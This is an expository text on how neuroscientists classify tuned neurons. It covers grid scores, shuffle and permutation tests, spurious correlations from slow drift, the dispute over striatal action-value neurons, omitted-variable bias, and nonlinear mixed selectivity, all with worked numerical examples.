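With 100 bins and 1,000 spikes, this is about 0.07 bits. The approximation is rough for 100 spikes, where the exact average is 0.82 bits. Finer bins increase the bias. Smoothing reduces it. If each of the ten random spikes is spread evenly over four bins of its own, the score drops from 3.3 bits to 1.3. But smoothing also lowers the scores of real fields.

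Passing a fixed information threshold is weak evidence that a cell is tuned if the cell fires rarely. *Modeling hippocampal spatial cells in rodents navigating in 3D environments* requires more than 0.3 bits per spike from a place cell, which an untuned cell with 100 spikes would easily reach. It also compares each cell with shuffled data, and this comparison rules out more untuned cells than the threshold does.

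Another common check is to compute one rate map from each half of the session and correlate the two. An untuned cell's spikes fall in different random places in each half, so its correlation averages about zero however few spikes it fires. Individual correlations still vary by chance, and smoothing increases this variation. For 400 equally visited bins, their standard deviation is about 0.05 without smoothing and 0.12 with the smoothing described above.

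Spatial information also does not depend on where the active bins are. A cell that fires evenly in four separate patches, each one sixty-fourth of the floor, scores the same 4 bits as the cell with a single field. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) therefore also requires a place cell in its artificial network to have fewer than three fields, with at least 35% of the unit's total activity in the largest.

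### The grid score, step by step

The grid score measures how close the arrangement of the fields is to a hexagonal lattice.

1. Slide a copy of the rate map over the original by some distance and direction, and compute the Pearson correlation between the two where they overlap.
2. Repeat this for every possible shift, and plot each correlation at the position of its shift. This plot is the autocorrelogram. It always has a peak of 1 at the centre, where the shift is zero. For a grid cell six more peaks surround it, because a shift from one field to a neighbouring field lines the whole lattice up again.
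3. Cut out a ring that contains the six peaks but not the central one.
4. Rotate the ring by 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° and 150°, and correlate each rotated copy with the original.
5. Take the lower of the correlations at 60° and 120°, and subtract the highest of those at 30°, 90° and 150°.

A hexagonal pattern matches itself when rotated by 60° or 120°, but at 30°, 90° and 150° its peaks fall between the original peaks. If the correlations are 0.7 at 60° and 120°, −0.2 at 30° and 150°, and −0.4 at 90°, the score is 0.7 minus the highest of the other three correlations, or 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. A square lattice matches itself at 90°, so its score is negative.

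Two of the five rotations are redundant. Sliding the copy left gives the same correlation as sliding it right, so an autocorrelogram looks the same when turned by 180°. The correlation at 120° therefore equals the one at 60°, and the correlation at 150° equals the one at 30°, apart from small errors in rotating a picture made of square bins.

The score also stays the same if high and low rates in the map are swapped, so a unit that falls silent at the points of a hexagonal lattice gets the same score as one that fires there.

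Laboratories differ in how they choose the region to score. *Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network* sets the ring's inner edge at half the distance to the nearest of the six peaks and its outer edge at one and a half times the distance to the farthest. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice* tries a series of circular samples and keeps the highest score. This raises the scores of random maps too, so the shuffled maps have to go through the same search.

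Kinkhabwala and colleagues also keep the best ring, but they describe subtracting the lowest of the three off-lattice correlations from the higher of the two on-lattice ones. In the example above, this would give 1.1 instead of 0.9. This may be a slip in the wording, but if it isn't, their scores can't be compared with other people's.

### Shuffling the spikes

As with orientation, shuffled data show what scores can arise by chance. The standard method shifts the whole spike train by a random amount of time relative to the animal's path and wraps the end around to the beginning. *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging* does this 1,000 times for each cell, with shifts of at least 30 seconds.

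Shifting the whole spike train preserves the intervals between spikes, which matters because many cells fire in bursts. Suppose a cell without spatial tuning fires 100 spikes in 20 bursts of five, with each burst falling within one of 100 equally visited spatial bins. Its spatial information is at least log₂5, or 2.3 bits. If the researcher moved each spike to a random time independently, the shuffled scores would average 0.82 bits and the cell would look strongly tuned. Shifted trains keep the bursts, so they also score at least 2.3 bits.

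*Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network* uses dithering, which shifts each spike in time by a random amount. If the shifts are small compared with the time the animal takes to cross a field, the randomized maps keep much of the real pattern and the threshold comes out too high.

Each cell can be compared with its own shuffles or with the pooled shuffles of all cells. Diehl, Hon and colleagues (2017), in *Grid and Nongrid Cells in Medial Entorhinal Cortex Represent Spatial Location*, note that many studies pool the shuffles and that this ignores the relation between a cell's firing rate and its spatial information. Because of the bias worked out above, pooling can misclassify cells. Suppose half the cells fire 100 spikes and half fire 1,000, on maps of 100 bins. The highest 5% of the pooled shuffles all come from the low-firing cells, and the threshold is about 0.93 bits. A high-firing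 cell with a true 0.5 bits fails, although its own shuffles average only 0.07 bits. Meanwhile, 10% of the untuned low-firing cells pass, twice the intended rate.

Diehl and colleagues recorded 345 MEC cells in seven rats and compared each cell with its own shuffles. To count as spatial, a cell needed both its spatial information and the correlation between its two half-session maps to exceed the 95th percentile of its shuffles. About 95% of the cells passed, including many that would have been classified as non-spatial under the pooled threshold. Grid cells made up 17.7% of the total and border cells, which fire along walls, made up 9.3%. The remaining 67.5% were spatial but had neither pattern. At most about 5% of cells would pass by chance, so most of these cells do respond to position or to something correlated with it. With enough data, though, even a very slight preference will pass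 the test.

Place cells have the same problem. *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* (Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers who record calcium signals, an optical stand-in for spikes, have no common standard for identifying place cells, and that the several methods they use each pick out a different set of cells.

*Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries* argues that the usual shuffle test can't show that a grid cell's fields form a lattice. The shuffle destroys all spatial tuning, so the test can only show that the cell is spatially tuned. A cell with four stable fields in haphazard positions may have a higher grid score than its shuffled spike trains because the fields happen to lie at roughly the right angles.

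That study used a bootstrap instead, which resamples the spikes and keeps most of the spatial pattern. A hexagon that depends on a few chance spikes tends to disappear when the spikes are redrawn, while a real grid persists. Of 3,780 rate maps from seven rats, 758 passed the whole procedure, with an average grid score of 1.26. The bootstrap doesn't fully resolve the objection, because four haphazard but stable fields would survive resampling too. A null distribution for that case would keep each cell's fields but move them to random positions. Kinkhabwala and colleagues did something similar for cells that fire near landmarks on a virtual track, testing whether the order of the firing fields was more regular than chance.

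### How high is high enough?

Hardcastle and colleagues set their threshold for grid cells at the 99th percentile of shuffled scores, as they did for head direction. The threshold was 0.57, and 101 of their 794 mouse cells passed. In *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, another study of mice, the 95th percentile of 115,000 shuffled scores was 0.47.

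Wang and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 units to predict what a simulated animal will sense next, and counted a unit as a grid cell if it scored above 0.3. They found 58 grid units with this threshold and 542 with the threshold of 0.1 that they used to survey 1,000 training configurations. They suggest that many of the additional units have triangular patterns but score below 0.3 because the patterns bend near the walls.

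More than 5% of the shuffled scores in the second mouse study must have been above 0.3. If the same proportion of the network's 2,048 units scored that high by chance, there would be over 100 of them, more than the 58 that Wang and colleagues found. This is only a rough comparison, because the network's maps contain a different kind of noise and Wang and colleagues also required each unit to have at least four fields. A better baseline would come from the network itself, for example before training, since untrained networks can also contain spatial units.

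The number of grid units also varies a lot from run to run. Ten networks that differed only in their random seed had an average of 30.0 grid units (standard deviation 19.2) and 299.4 place units (standard deviation 4.9). Wang and colleagues report that the number of grid units fell from 58 to 3 when they dropped the rule that each unit must be either excitatory or inhibitory. But 3 is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the average for networks with the rule, so one run without it is weak evidence that the rule matters.

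Even at the same percentile, classification depends on how many sessions a cell must pass. *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity* classifies a cell as a grid cell if it passes the 95th percentile in any one session. *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* requires a cell to pass in two sessions, one before and one after the main experiment. If an untuned cell has an independent 5% chance of passing in each of two sessions, the first rule accepts 9.75% of such cells and the second accepts 0.25%.

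### Are grid cells a separate class?

A threshold is easiest to defend when the scores fall into two groups with a gap between them. Kinkhabwala and colleagues scored 789 MEC units for grids, borders, head direction and visual landmarks, and each set of scores formed a continuum instead. Of the landmark cells, 28% also qualified as grid cells. Hardcastle and colleagues found many cells that respond to several variables at once, and they warn that thresholds can split a continuous population into artificial types.

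Cells may still fall into two distinct groups even when their scores form a continuum. Ten or twenty minutes of recording gives a noisy score, and noise can fill the gap between the groups.

*One-shot entorhinal maps* tried to separate grid cells from other cells by using more of the data. With the 99th percentile of shuffles as the threshold, the researchers saw a fair number of accepted cells without a clear hexagon and rejected cells with one. They then applied UMAP to the whole autocorrelograms, which arranged them on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, and looked for clusters. This separated grid cells from the others more reliably, but the researchers still judged this by eye, and UMAP can make gaps look wider than they are.

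Changing the box gives better evidence that spatial cells without a grid or border are a separate class. Diehl and colleagues recorded the same cells in a round and a square box, and in a black and a white one. When the shape or colour changed, the grid cells' patterns moved by 1.3 or 2.8 cm more than between two sessions in the same box. The patterns of the spatial cells without a grid or border moved by 13.1 or 15.3 cm more. These movements were measured without using the grid score, so the difference is not just due to the choice of threshold. It may be slightly exaggerated, because the grid-cell analysis left out one of the four rats in the colour experiment, whose grids had not stayed in place.

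### Variation within a module

An animal's grid cells fall into a handful of groups called modules. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes the standard picture, in which all cells in a module have the same tuning curve, shifted to different positions, so their lattices share one spacing and one orientation. This would make it easy for the brain to keep track of movement, because after a step north, the next cell to fire would always be the one whose lattice lies one step further north. It would also make fitting easy, because one curve would describe the whole module and each cell would need only two numbers for its position.

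*Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules enhances encoding* tested whether grid cells in the same module have the same spacing and orientation. In one module, recorded in a rat for about 130 minutes, 74 cells had grid scores above 0.85. Their spacings ranged from 65 to 90 cm and their orientations from 2 to 9 degrees. Measurement error could produce this spread, so the researchers cut the recording into 30-second pieces, randomly divided the pieces into two halves 100 times, and measured each cell in both halves each time. If all the cells had the same true spacing and orientation, one cell's measurements should differ between halves about as much as measurements from different cells do.

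In the long recording, 82 grid cells passed the stability checks, and for 95% of them, orientation varied more between cells than within the cell. The figure was 80% for all 420 cells across the modules tested. If the cells had identical lattices, it would be about half.

The variation may help to tell places apart. If all the cells in a module had identical lattices, their combined activity would be the same at two places one lattice step apart, however many cells there were. In simulations with realistic variation, a simple linear decoder used 1,024 cells from a single module to locate the animal to within about 20 cm in a box 1.5 metres square. With identical lattices, adding cells hardly improved the decoder's accuracy. The journal *eLife*'s assessment of the study described the evidence for this benefit of variation as convincing.

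Each grid cell's tuning curve therefore needs its own spacing and orientation. If two cells in a module share a field at one wall but have spacings of 70 and 80 cm, the second field out from the wall field will be 20 cm farther along in one cell than in the other, so a single curve for the module would be wrong for at least one of them.

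## How can a neuron appear tuned to something it does not encode?

A tuning curve can be clear and statistically significant even though the neuron does not encode the variable on the axis. This can happen when the firing rate and the variable both change slowly and line up by chance, or when the neuron responds to something else that tends to accompany the variable.

### Two slow series

The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes an experiment in which a mouse sees images mostly on one side for about 100 trials, then mostly on the other. Suppose the images start mostly on the left, and the electrode slips away from a cell after the first 100 trials. The recording then shows a cell that fires while the images are mostly on the left and stops firing when they are mostly on the right. A standard test treats the 200 trials as independent observations, so the evidence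 for tuning looks overwhelming. But the correlation comes from only two events, the slip and the change of side, which happened at about the same time.

The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons with drifting firing rates over 200 trials and used them to predict a separately generated behavioural variable. The standard test gave a significant result in all 1,000 simulations, whether the variable switched between two values or drifted continuously.

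A simple model shows how large the effect can be. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fraction ρ of the previous value plus fresh noise, so values k steps apart have a correlation of ρ^k. For two unrelated series of length n, the variance of their measured correlation is about

(1/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (ρ1ρ2)^k] = (1/n) · (1 + ρ1ρ2) / (1 − ρ1ρ2), where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

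For independent samples the variance would be 1/n. The two series are therefore worth only

n_eff = n(1 − ρ1ρ2) / (1 + ρ1ρ2)

independent samples, a result that Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, credit to a 1935 paper by Bartlett. With 1,000 samples and both autocorrelations at 0.95, n_eff is 1,000 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 51.

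At the usual 5% level, any correlation beyond ±0.062 is significant in a test that assumes 1,000 independent samples. With 51 effective samples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.14, so about two thirds of unrelated pairs exceed that threshold. The threshold should be about ±0.27.

In brain imaging, for example, Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's, and about 35% of the correlations were significant. With their own correction, which is more general than Bartlett's, 2.6% were significant.

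Bartlett's formula is approximate. *On Bartlett's Test for Correlation Between Time Series* warns that it can work poorly for short series, such as 30 samples with both autocorrelations at 0.9, where it gives an n_eff of about three. If both series wander without returning to an average, ρ1 and ρ2 are both 1 and n_eff is zero, however long the recording. If either autocorrelation is zero, n_eff equals n, so an experimenter who can choose the variable independently on every trial is protected from the neuron's drift.

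Testing on held-out data doesn't solve the problem, because a coincidence that lasts for a hundred trials will appear in both the fitting data and the test data. When Harris held out random trials, the unrelated neurons improved the predictions in 100% of simulations. Holding out stretches of consecutive trials reduced this to 54% for the switching variable and 92% for the drifting one. Predicting only later trials from earlier ones reduced it to 1% and 61%, respectively.

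The standard shuffle for place and grid cells, which shifts the spike train and wraps its end around to the beginning, also gave too many false positives. If a cell fires faster at the end of a session than at the start, wrapping creates a jump that the real recording doesn't have. The shuffled data then match a slow variable less well than they should, and the threshold comes out too low. I expect this to matter less for maps of position, since a foraging rat crosses the box many times in a session.

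Harris also tested a shift without wrapping. He kept the middle of the behavioural record fixed, slid the neural record up to 19 trials in either direction, and counted a result as significant only if the true alignment gave the best match. Fewer than 3% of unrelated pairs passed. This method is safe as long as one of the two series is stationary, meaning it has no consistent trend from the start to the end of every session.

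### The dispute over action values

An action value is the reward that an animal expects from an action, such as choosing the left of two options. In a common model of learning, the animal updates the value Q of the action it has just chosen:

new Q = Q + α(R − Q),

where R is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. With α = 0.1, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a reward and falls to 0.45 without one, so the values change slowly. Several studies had reported that between 10 and 40% of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent action values.

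Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated such an experiment in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, with two actions and four blocks of trials. In each block, one action was rewarded with a probability of 0.5 and the other with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. A session lasted 174 trials on average. They also simulated 20,000 neurons with no connection to the task. Each neuron's firing rate started at 2.5 spikes per second and changed on each trial by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. By the end of a session, a typical neuron's firing rate had drifted by about 1.3 spikes per second.

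They then ran the standard test, which fits each neuron's spike counts with a weighted sum of the two action values and counts the neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two weights is significant. About 9.5% of neurons should pass by chance, but 42% of the drifting neurons passed, as did 42% of the simulated neurons that really followed an action value. So in this simulation, passing the test did not help distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

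Real neurons drift enough to cause the same error. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired the simulated action values with recordings from unrelated experiments. The test classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as tuned to those values, along with 23% of recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats. If a neuron's firing rate follows a random walk, adding trials makes false positives more common, because the significance threshold keeps falling while the chance correlations stay large.

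Their remedy is a permutation test across sessions. A neuron that follows action values should match the values from its own session better than those from sessions on other days. They fitted each neuron's spike counts with the action values from every session, and accepted the neuron only if the result for its own session was more extreme than 95% of the results. About 10% of the drifting neurons passed, as expected by chance, but only 29% of the true action-value neurons did.

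Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied both tests to earlier recordings of 214 neurons in the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The recordings came from rats learning which of two actions brought more reward, and the researchers analysed three phases of the task separately. At a stricter significance level of 1%, 32% of the neurons seemed to represent action values by the standard test and 3.6% by the permutation test. Chance alone would give about 2%.

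The drop from 32% to 3.6% shows that the original evidence was unreliable, but the neurons may still encode action values. The permutation test missed most of the true action-value neurons in the simulation, and it would miss even more at the 1% level. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein say only that better experiments are needed to test the claim.

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalyzing their earlier recordings. In 383 sessions, 27 rats had chosen between the two arms of a maze to get water. The researchers analyzed spikes from 2,613 neurons in eight brain areas, including three parts of the striatum, during the last two seconds of a delay before each choice.

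They first checked their methods on simulated neurons without value coding, generated by a first-order autoregressive process and matched to the real neurons' average autocorrelation from one trial to the next. With the standard test, just over 10% of these neurons passed, where chance would give 5%. Four other methods all gave about 5%:

- session permutation, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had used it
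- pseudosessions, in which a model of the rat's learning generates artificial behaviour for comparison
- phase randomization, which splits a neuron's series of spike counts into waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again
- a version of phase randomization that also restores the original distribution of spike counts

When Shin and colleagues applied pseudosessions and both kinds of phase randomization to the real recordings, they found more action-value neurons than chance would produce in seven of the eight areas, all but the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation gave somewhat lower proportions, but still above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

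Shin and colleagues object to session permutation because their sessions were too similar. Every session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side always changed between blocks, so the action values in one session tended to rise and fall with those in another, or in exact opposition to them. In the extreme case, where all sessions had identical or opposite action values, a neuron that followed the values perfectly would match every session equally well and could never pass the test. Shin and colleagues therefore consider phase randomization more accurate for such experiments.

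The objection is sound, but it only explains why the test may miss real action-value neurons. It gives no reason to distrust the results from the areas that passed, which are the best evidence in the reply.

The results from phase randomization are weaker evidence, because Harris found that this method, too, produces many false positives. It makes the end of each artificial series join up with its beginning, which real drift need not do, and it adds fast fluctuations that make the artificial series match slow variables less well. Harris's neurons drifted in gradual steps, whereas those of Shin and colleagues came from a process that suits the method much better.

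Their simulation also made another remedy, adding the neuron's spike counts from previous trials to the model, look more effective than it is. The remedy brought false positives down to chance in their simulated neurons, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had found that it failed on random walks and on real recordings from unrelated experiments. Testing phase randomization on unrelated recordings would be more convincing than another simulation.

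The number of action-value neurons and the areas that contain them therefore remain unsettled. The two groups also analysed different recordings, so each could be right about its own data.

### A variable left out

An accidental match between two drifting series should disappear when the experiment is repeated, but a match caused by a third variable can recur every time. Suppose a cell fires at 10 Hz (spikes per second) when the animal faces north and is silent otherwise. The animal faces north 80% of the time at one wall and 20% of the time at the opposite wall. The rate map shows 10 × 0.8 = 8 Hz at the first wall and 10 × 0.2 = 2 Hz at the second. The cell seems to have a firing field at the first wall, although for any given heading it fires equally at both.

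This false field would appear in both halves of the session. Shifting the spikes in time would destroy it, so it would also stand out from the shuffled data. A longer recording would only measure it more precisely.

The general name for this error is omitted-variable bias. Suppose the true response is

r = a + βx + γh + noise,

where x is the variable in the model and h the one left out. If the experimenter fits x alone, the estimated slope is on average β + δγ, where δ is the slope of h against x. In the example, x is 1 at the first wall and 0 at the second, and h is 1 when the animal faces north and 0 otherwise. Position has no effect of its own, so β = 0. Heading has an effect of γ = 10, and δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The false effect of position is therefore 6 Hz, the difference between 8 and 2. It would be zero if heading did not affect the cell or if the animal faced north equally often at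 both walls.

Stevenson (2018), in *Omitted Variable Bias in GLMs of Neural Spiking Activity*, measured how much tuning curves change when a model includes variables that researchers usually omit. In 68 place cells from one recording of a foraging rat, he added running speed and heading. The variation across the rate map fell by 9% on average and by 27% in one example cell, but the firing fields stayed in the same places. In 81 cells of a monkey's motor cortex, adding arm speed reduced the tuning to movement direction by only 3% on average. Individual cells changed more, and the preferred direction shifted significantly in about 10% of the cells.

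These corrections are modest, and none suggests that the tuning of place cells or direction-tuned cells is an artifact. They matter more when researchers compare tuning strength between two conditions, because an animal that runs faster in one condition could produce a difference of this size.

Many models of spiking multiply the effects of different variables instead of adding them. In these models, leaving out one variable can bias the tuning curve for another even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a cell's rate is proportional to e^h, where h is the animal's speed relative to its average. At one wall h is always 0, and at the other it is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. The average speed is the same at both walls, so position and speed are uncorrelated. But the average of e^(−1) and e^1 is 1.54, so the cell fires 54% more at the second wall. Stevenson warns that bias can occur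 in such models even in a randomized experiment. If h is independent of position, however, leaving it out multiplies the tuning curve by a constant and doesn't change its shape.

### Value or choice?

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein raised a related objection to action-value neurons that would apply even without drift. An animal can learn which action to prefer by adjusting its probability of choosing each one, without computing what each is worth. They simulated this kind of learning and neurons whose activity followed the choice probabilities. The standard test classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons.

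The probability of choosing an action rises with that action's value and falls with the value of the other, so these neurons should have shown significant effects of both. But spike counts are noisy, and often only one effect was significant. The standard test then wrongly treats the nonsignificant effect as absent. Adding the animal's actual choices to the model hardly helped, since 36% of the neurons still passed.

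Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose testing each neuron against the sum and the difference of the two action values, Q1 and Q2. The covariance of Q1 + Q2 and Q1 − Q2 is Var(Q1) − Var(Q2), which is zero if the two values vary equally. A neuron that follows the probability of choice should respond only to the difference, while a neuron that follows one action value should respond to both the sum and the difference. When they required both responses in a simulated experiment with randomly mixed trials, 32% of action-value neurons passed, compared with 5% of choice-probability neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons.

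Shin and colleagues also found that, depending on the brain area, 26 to 63% of the rats' action-value neurons responded to the sum of the two action values and 13 to 43% to their difference. At most 23% responded to an action value alone. Shin and colleagues conclude that most action-value neurons carry a mixture of signals. So even if they are right about drift, few of these neurons represent only the value of one action.

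They found similar mixtures in three monkeys, whose options changed at random from trial to trial, so drift can't be the explanation. But the monkeys were shown what was on offer by symbols on a screen, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had already objected that in such experiments a neuron may respond to the value of a cue rather than an action. The paper on the monkeys is also inconsistent about when the spikes occurred. One passage places them in the second before the symbols appeared, when the monkeys couldn't have known the values, but elsewhere the paper places them in the cue period, which is presumably correct.

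### Separating the variables

The simplest remedy is to measure both variables and split the data by one of them. At both walls, the north-facing cell fires at 10 Hz when the animal faces north and not at all when it doesn't, so the false field disappears. Fitting all the variables in one model does the same without splitting the data into ever smaller pieces.

Joint fitting becomes less precise as the correlation between the variables grows. With equal time at the two walls, the correlation between wall and heading in the example is 0.6, which increases the variance of the estimated position effect by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6²), or about 1.6. If the animal faced north 99% of the time at one wall and 1% at the other, the correlation would be 0.98 and the factor about 25. At 100% and 0%, no amount of data would separate the two effects. *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination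 in olfactory cortex* points out that a model also can't separate the responses to two events that always occur the same interval apart.

Joint fitting also needs accurate measurements. Suppose the tracking system misjudges whether the animal is facing north 10% of the time. Among the moments it labels as north, the cell fires at 9.7 Hz at the first wall and 6.9 Hz at the second, because a larger share of those labels is wrong at the second wall. The 2.8 Hz difference falsely looks like an effect of position, even after controlling for measured heading.

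A model can't include a variable that nobody knows about. *Recurrent interactions can explain the variance in single trial responses*, a study of the visual cortex, acknowledges that nobody knows or can observe everything that drives a cell there. The researchers therefore judged each variable by how much worse the model predicted new data without it, and did not interpret the fitted coefficients. This approach is safer because it only supports claims about prediction, but it doesn't show what the cell encodes. If heading is missing from the model, position will still improve the predictions for the north-facing cell.

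Adding variables to a model can also remove real tuning. When Stevenson added the total activity of the other recorded neurons to a model of 90 cells in a monkey's visual cortex, the cells' tuning to the direction of motion fell by 15%. Because the other neurons also respond to direction, the added variable could have absorbed some genuine tuning. He checked this by shuffling the trials within each direction, which keeps the neurons' shared tuning but breaks their shared fluctuations from trial to trial. The reduction disappeared, so it came mostly from the fluctuations.

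Drift makes this harder, because the experimenter has to show that a neuron follows one slow variable even after accounting for another. Harris notes that neither pseudosessions nor session permutation can show this when the two variables depend on each other in an unknown way. He proposes an approximate test that requires several repeats of the experiment.

Breaking the correlations in the experiment itself is usually better. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose randomly mixing trials from four colour-coded contexts, each with its own reward probabilities. When they simulated this and compared spike counts late in the session with the true reward probabilities, 59% of action-value neurons passed the test, compared with only 8.5% of drifting ones. They had to use the true probabilities because an animal's estimated values still change slowly when the trials are mixed, and using those estimates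 brought the false positives back.

An experimenter can't set an animal's speed or motivation as freely as a colour on a screen, although Harris suggests making the animal run at random times set by the apparatus. A researcher studying a language model can write texts in which the variables are independent, but ordinary text has its own autocorrelation.

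## What does a one-variable curve miss when a neuron responds to several variables?

Making the variables independent prevents false effects in a tuning curve, but the curve still averages over everything except the variable on its axis. If a neuron responds to two variables, this averaging can hide how their effects combine, and sometimes hides the response completely.

Such mixed selectivity is linear if the variables have separate effects that add up, and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on the other. For two variables A and B, each either present or absent, the test is the interaction

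r(both) − r(A only) − r(B only) + r(neither),

which is zero for linear mixing. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines nonlinear mixed selectivity in the same way, as an interaction effect in an analysis of variance.

The table gives firing rates in spikes per second for four invented neurons. A and B are independent, and each is present half the time.

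| Neuron | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Curve for A (absent → present) | Curve for B (absent → present) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to A alone | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 → 8 | 5 → 5 | 0 |
| Adds A and B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 0 |
| Multiplies A and B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 4 |
| Fires for A or B but not both | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | −20 |

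The adding and multiplying neurons have identical tuning curves, although their firing rates differ in every condition. The last neuron, which computes exclusive or (XOR), has two flat curves. Neither curve explains any of the variation in its response, and neither does their sum, but A and B together determine its rate exactly.

The flat curves also depend on how often B occurs. If B is present 70% of the time, the XOR neuron's average rate falls from 7 without A to 3 with A, so A appears to suppress it. If B is present 30% of the time, the rate rises from 3 to 7 and A appears to excite it. For the adding neuron, changing how often B occurs only moves the curve for A up or down.

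### Why a readout needs a product

Suppose another neuron has to signal that exactly one of A and B is present. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. If one input carries A and the other carries B, with weights w_A and w_B, three conditions have to hold:

- w_A and w_B are each greater than θ, so that it responds to either one alone.
- θ is at least 0, so that it stays silent when neither is present.
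- w_A + w_B is at most θ, so that it stays silent when both are present.

The first condition makes the sum of the weights greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the third condition can't hold. Using inputs that are themselves weighted sums of A and B doesn't help, because a weighted sum of those inputs is still a weighted sum of A and B.

One more input, active only when both are present, solves the problem:

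XOR = A + B − 2AB.

Two yes-or-no variables, A and B, give four conditions, and there are 16 ways to divide these into "respond" and "stay silent". A readout with a threshold can produce 14 of them from A and B alone, and all 16 if it also receives the product AB. An artificial neuron with a ReLU can compute this product, since max(0, A + B − 1) is 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, are tuned to mixtures of aspects of a task. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) argued that nonlinear mixing is useful because it lets simple readouts compute many more functions.

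Mice can learn a task with this structure. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) had mice run through a virtual maze whose walls were first black or white. After a delay, a black wall appeared on one side and a white wall on the other, and the mouse had to turn towards the colour it had seen first. The mouse needs both the remembered colour and the arrangement of the walls to know which way to turn. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly in about 90% of trials. Kira and colleagues found neurons in the back of the cortex that responded to combinations of the remembered and current cues. These responses emerged as the mice learned the task, and the neurons' activity was more informative before correct choices than before errors.

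A neuron that fires before left turns would have flat tuning curves for the remembered colour and for the arrangement of the walls. But it has a simple one-variable curve for the direction of the turn. Whether a neuron counts as mixed therefore depends partly on which variables the experimenter lists.

### Fewer errors for the same activity

Nonlinear mixing can also make a code more reliable. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes for objects with K features, each with n possible values. Each neuron in a code of order O fires for one combination of O feature values. If the objects are squares or triangles, coloured red or blue, the code of order 1 has one neuron for each shape and one for each colour. The code of order 2 has one neuron for each combination of shape and colour, such as red squares.

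A decoder is most likely to confuse the two objects whose patterns of activity are closest together. Johnston and colleagues measure this distance relative to the code's energy, which is the sum of the squared firing rates:

(smallest distance)² / energy = 2O/K.

In the example, a red square activates two neurons in the code of order 1, so the energy is 2. Changing the square to blue switches one neuron off and another on, so the squared distance is also 2 and the ratio of squared distance to energy is 1. In the code of order 2, only one neuron is active at a time. The squared distance is still 2 but the energy is 1, so the ratio is 2.

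If each neuron's noise is Gaussian and both codes have an energy of 16 times its variance, a decoder choosing between these two objects errs 2.3% of the time with the first code and 0.23% with the second. Johnston and colleagues count additive mixing as pure selectivity in this comparison, so the benefit comes from nonlinear mixing.

The drawback is the number of neurons. If each feature has n values, a code of order O needs n^O neurons for each possible choice of O features. With six features of ten values each, a code of order 1 needs 60 neurons and a code of order 6 needs a million. Also, when the order equals the number of features, all the patterns are equally far apart, so a mistake is as likely to produce a completely different object as a similar one.

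### Fitting several variables at once

Hardcastle and colleagues used a linear-nonlinear-Poisson model to look for mixed selectivity in the 794 neurons described earlier from the mouse medial entorhinal cortex. They divided position into 400 bins, head direction into 18, running speed into 10, and the phase of the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation in brain activity, into 18. Each bin has its own weight, so the full model has 446 weights and assumes no particular shape for any tuning curve.

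For each 20-millisecond step, the model adds the weights of the bins that the animal currently occupies and takes the exponential of the sum:

expected spikes = exp(w_position + w_direction + w_speed + w_theta).

The actual number of spikes follows a Poisson distribution with this mean. Suppose a model with only position and direction has a weight of −3 for the animal's current position and 0.7 for its current direction. The expected number of spikes is exp(−2.3), or 0.1, which corresponds to 5 spikes per second. If the animal turns and the direction weight becomes −0.7, the rate falls to 1.2 spikes per second. At a position with a weight of −2, the same turn reduces the rate from 13.6 to 3.4. The turn divides the rate by about four at both positions because the model adds the weights before taking the exponential.

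Hardcastle and colleagues tested whether real cells add or multiply the effects of position and head direction. For each cell, they sorted positions into four groups by firing rate and drew a separate head-direction curve for each group. Adding the effects would only shift the curve upwards at the more active positions, while multiplying them would stretch it. The range of the curve grew with the firing rate in 85 of 89 cells, and multiplication described the curves better than addition in 58 of the 75 cells where the two were compared directly.

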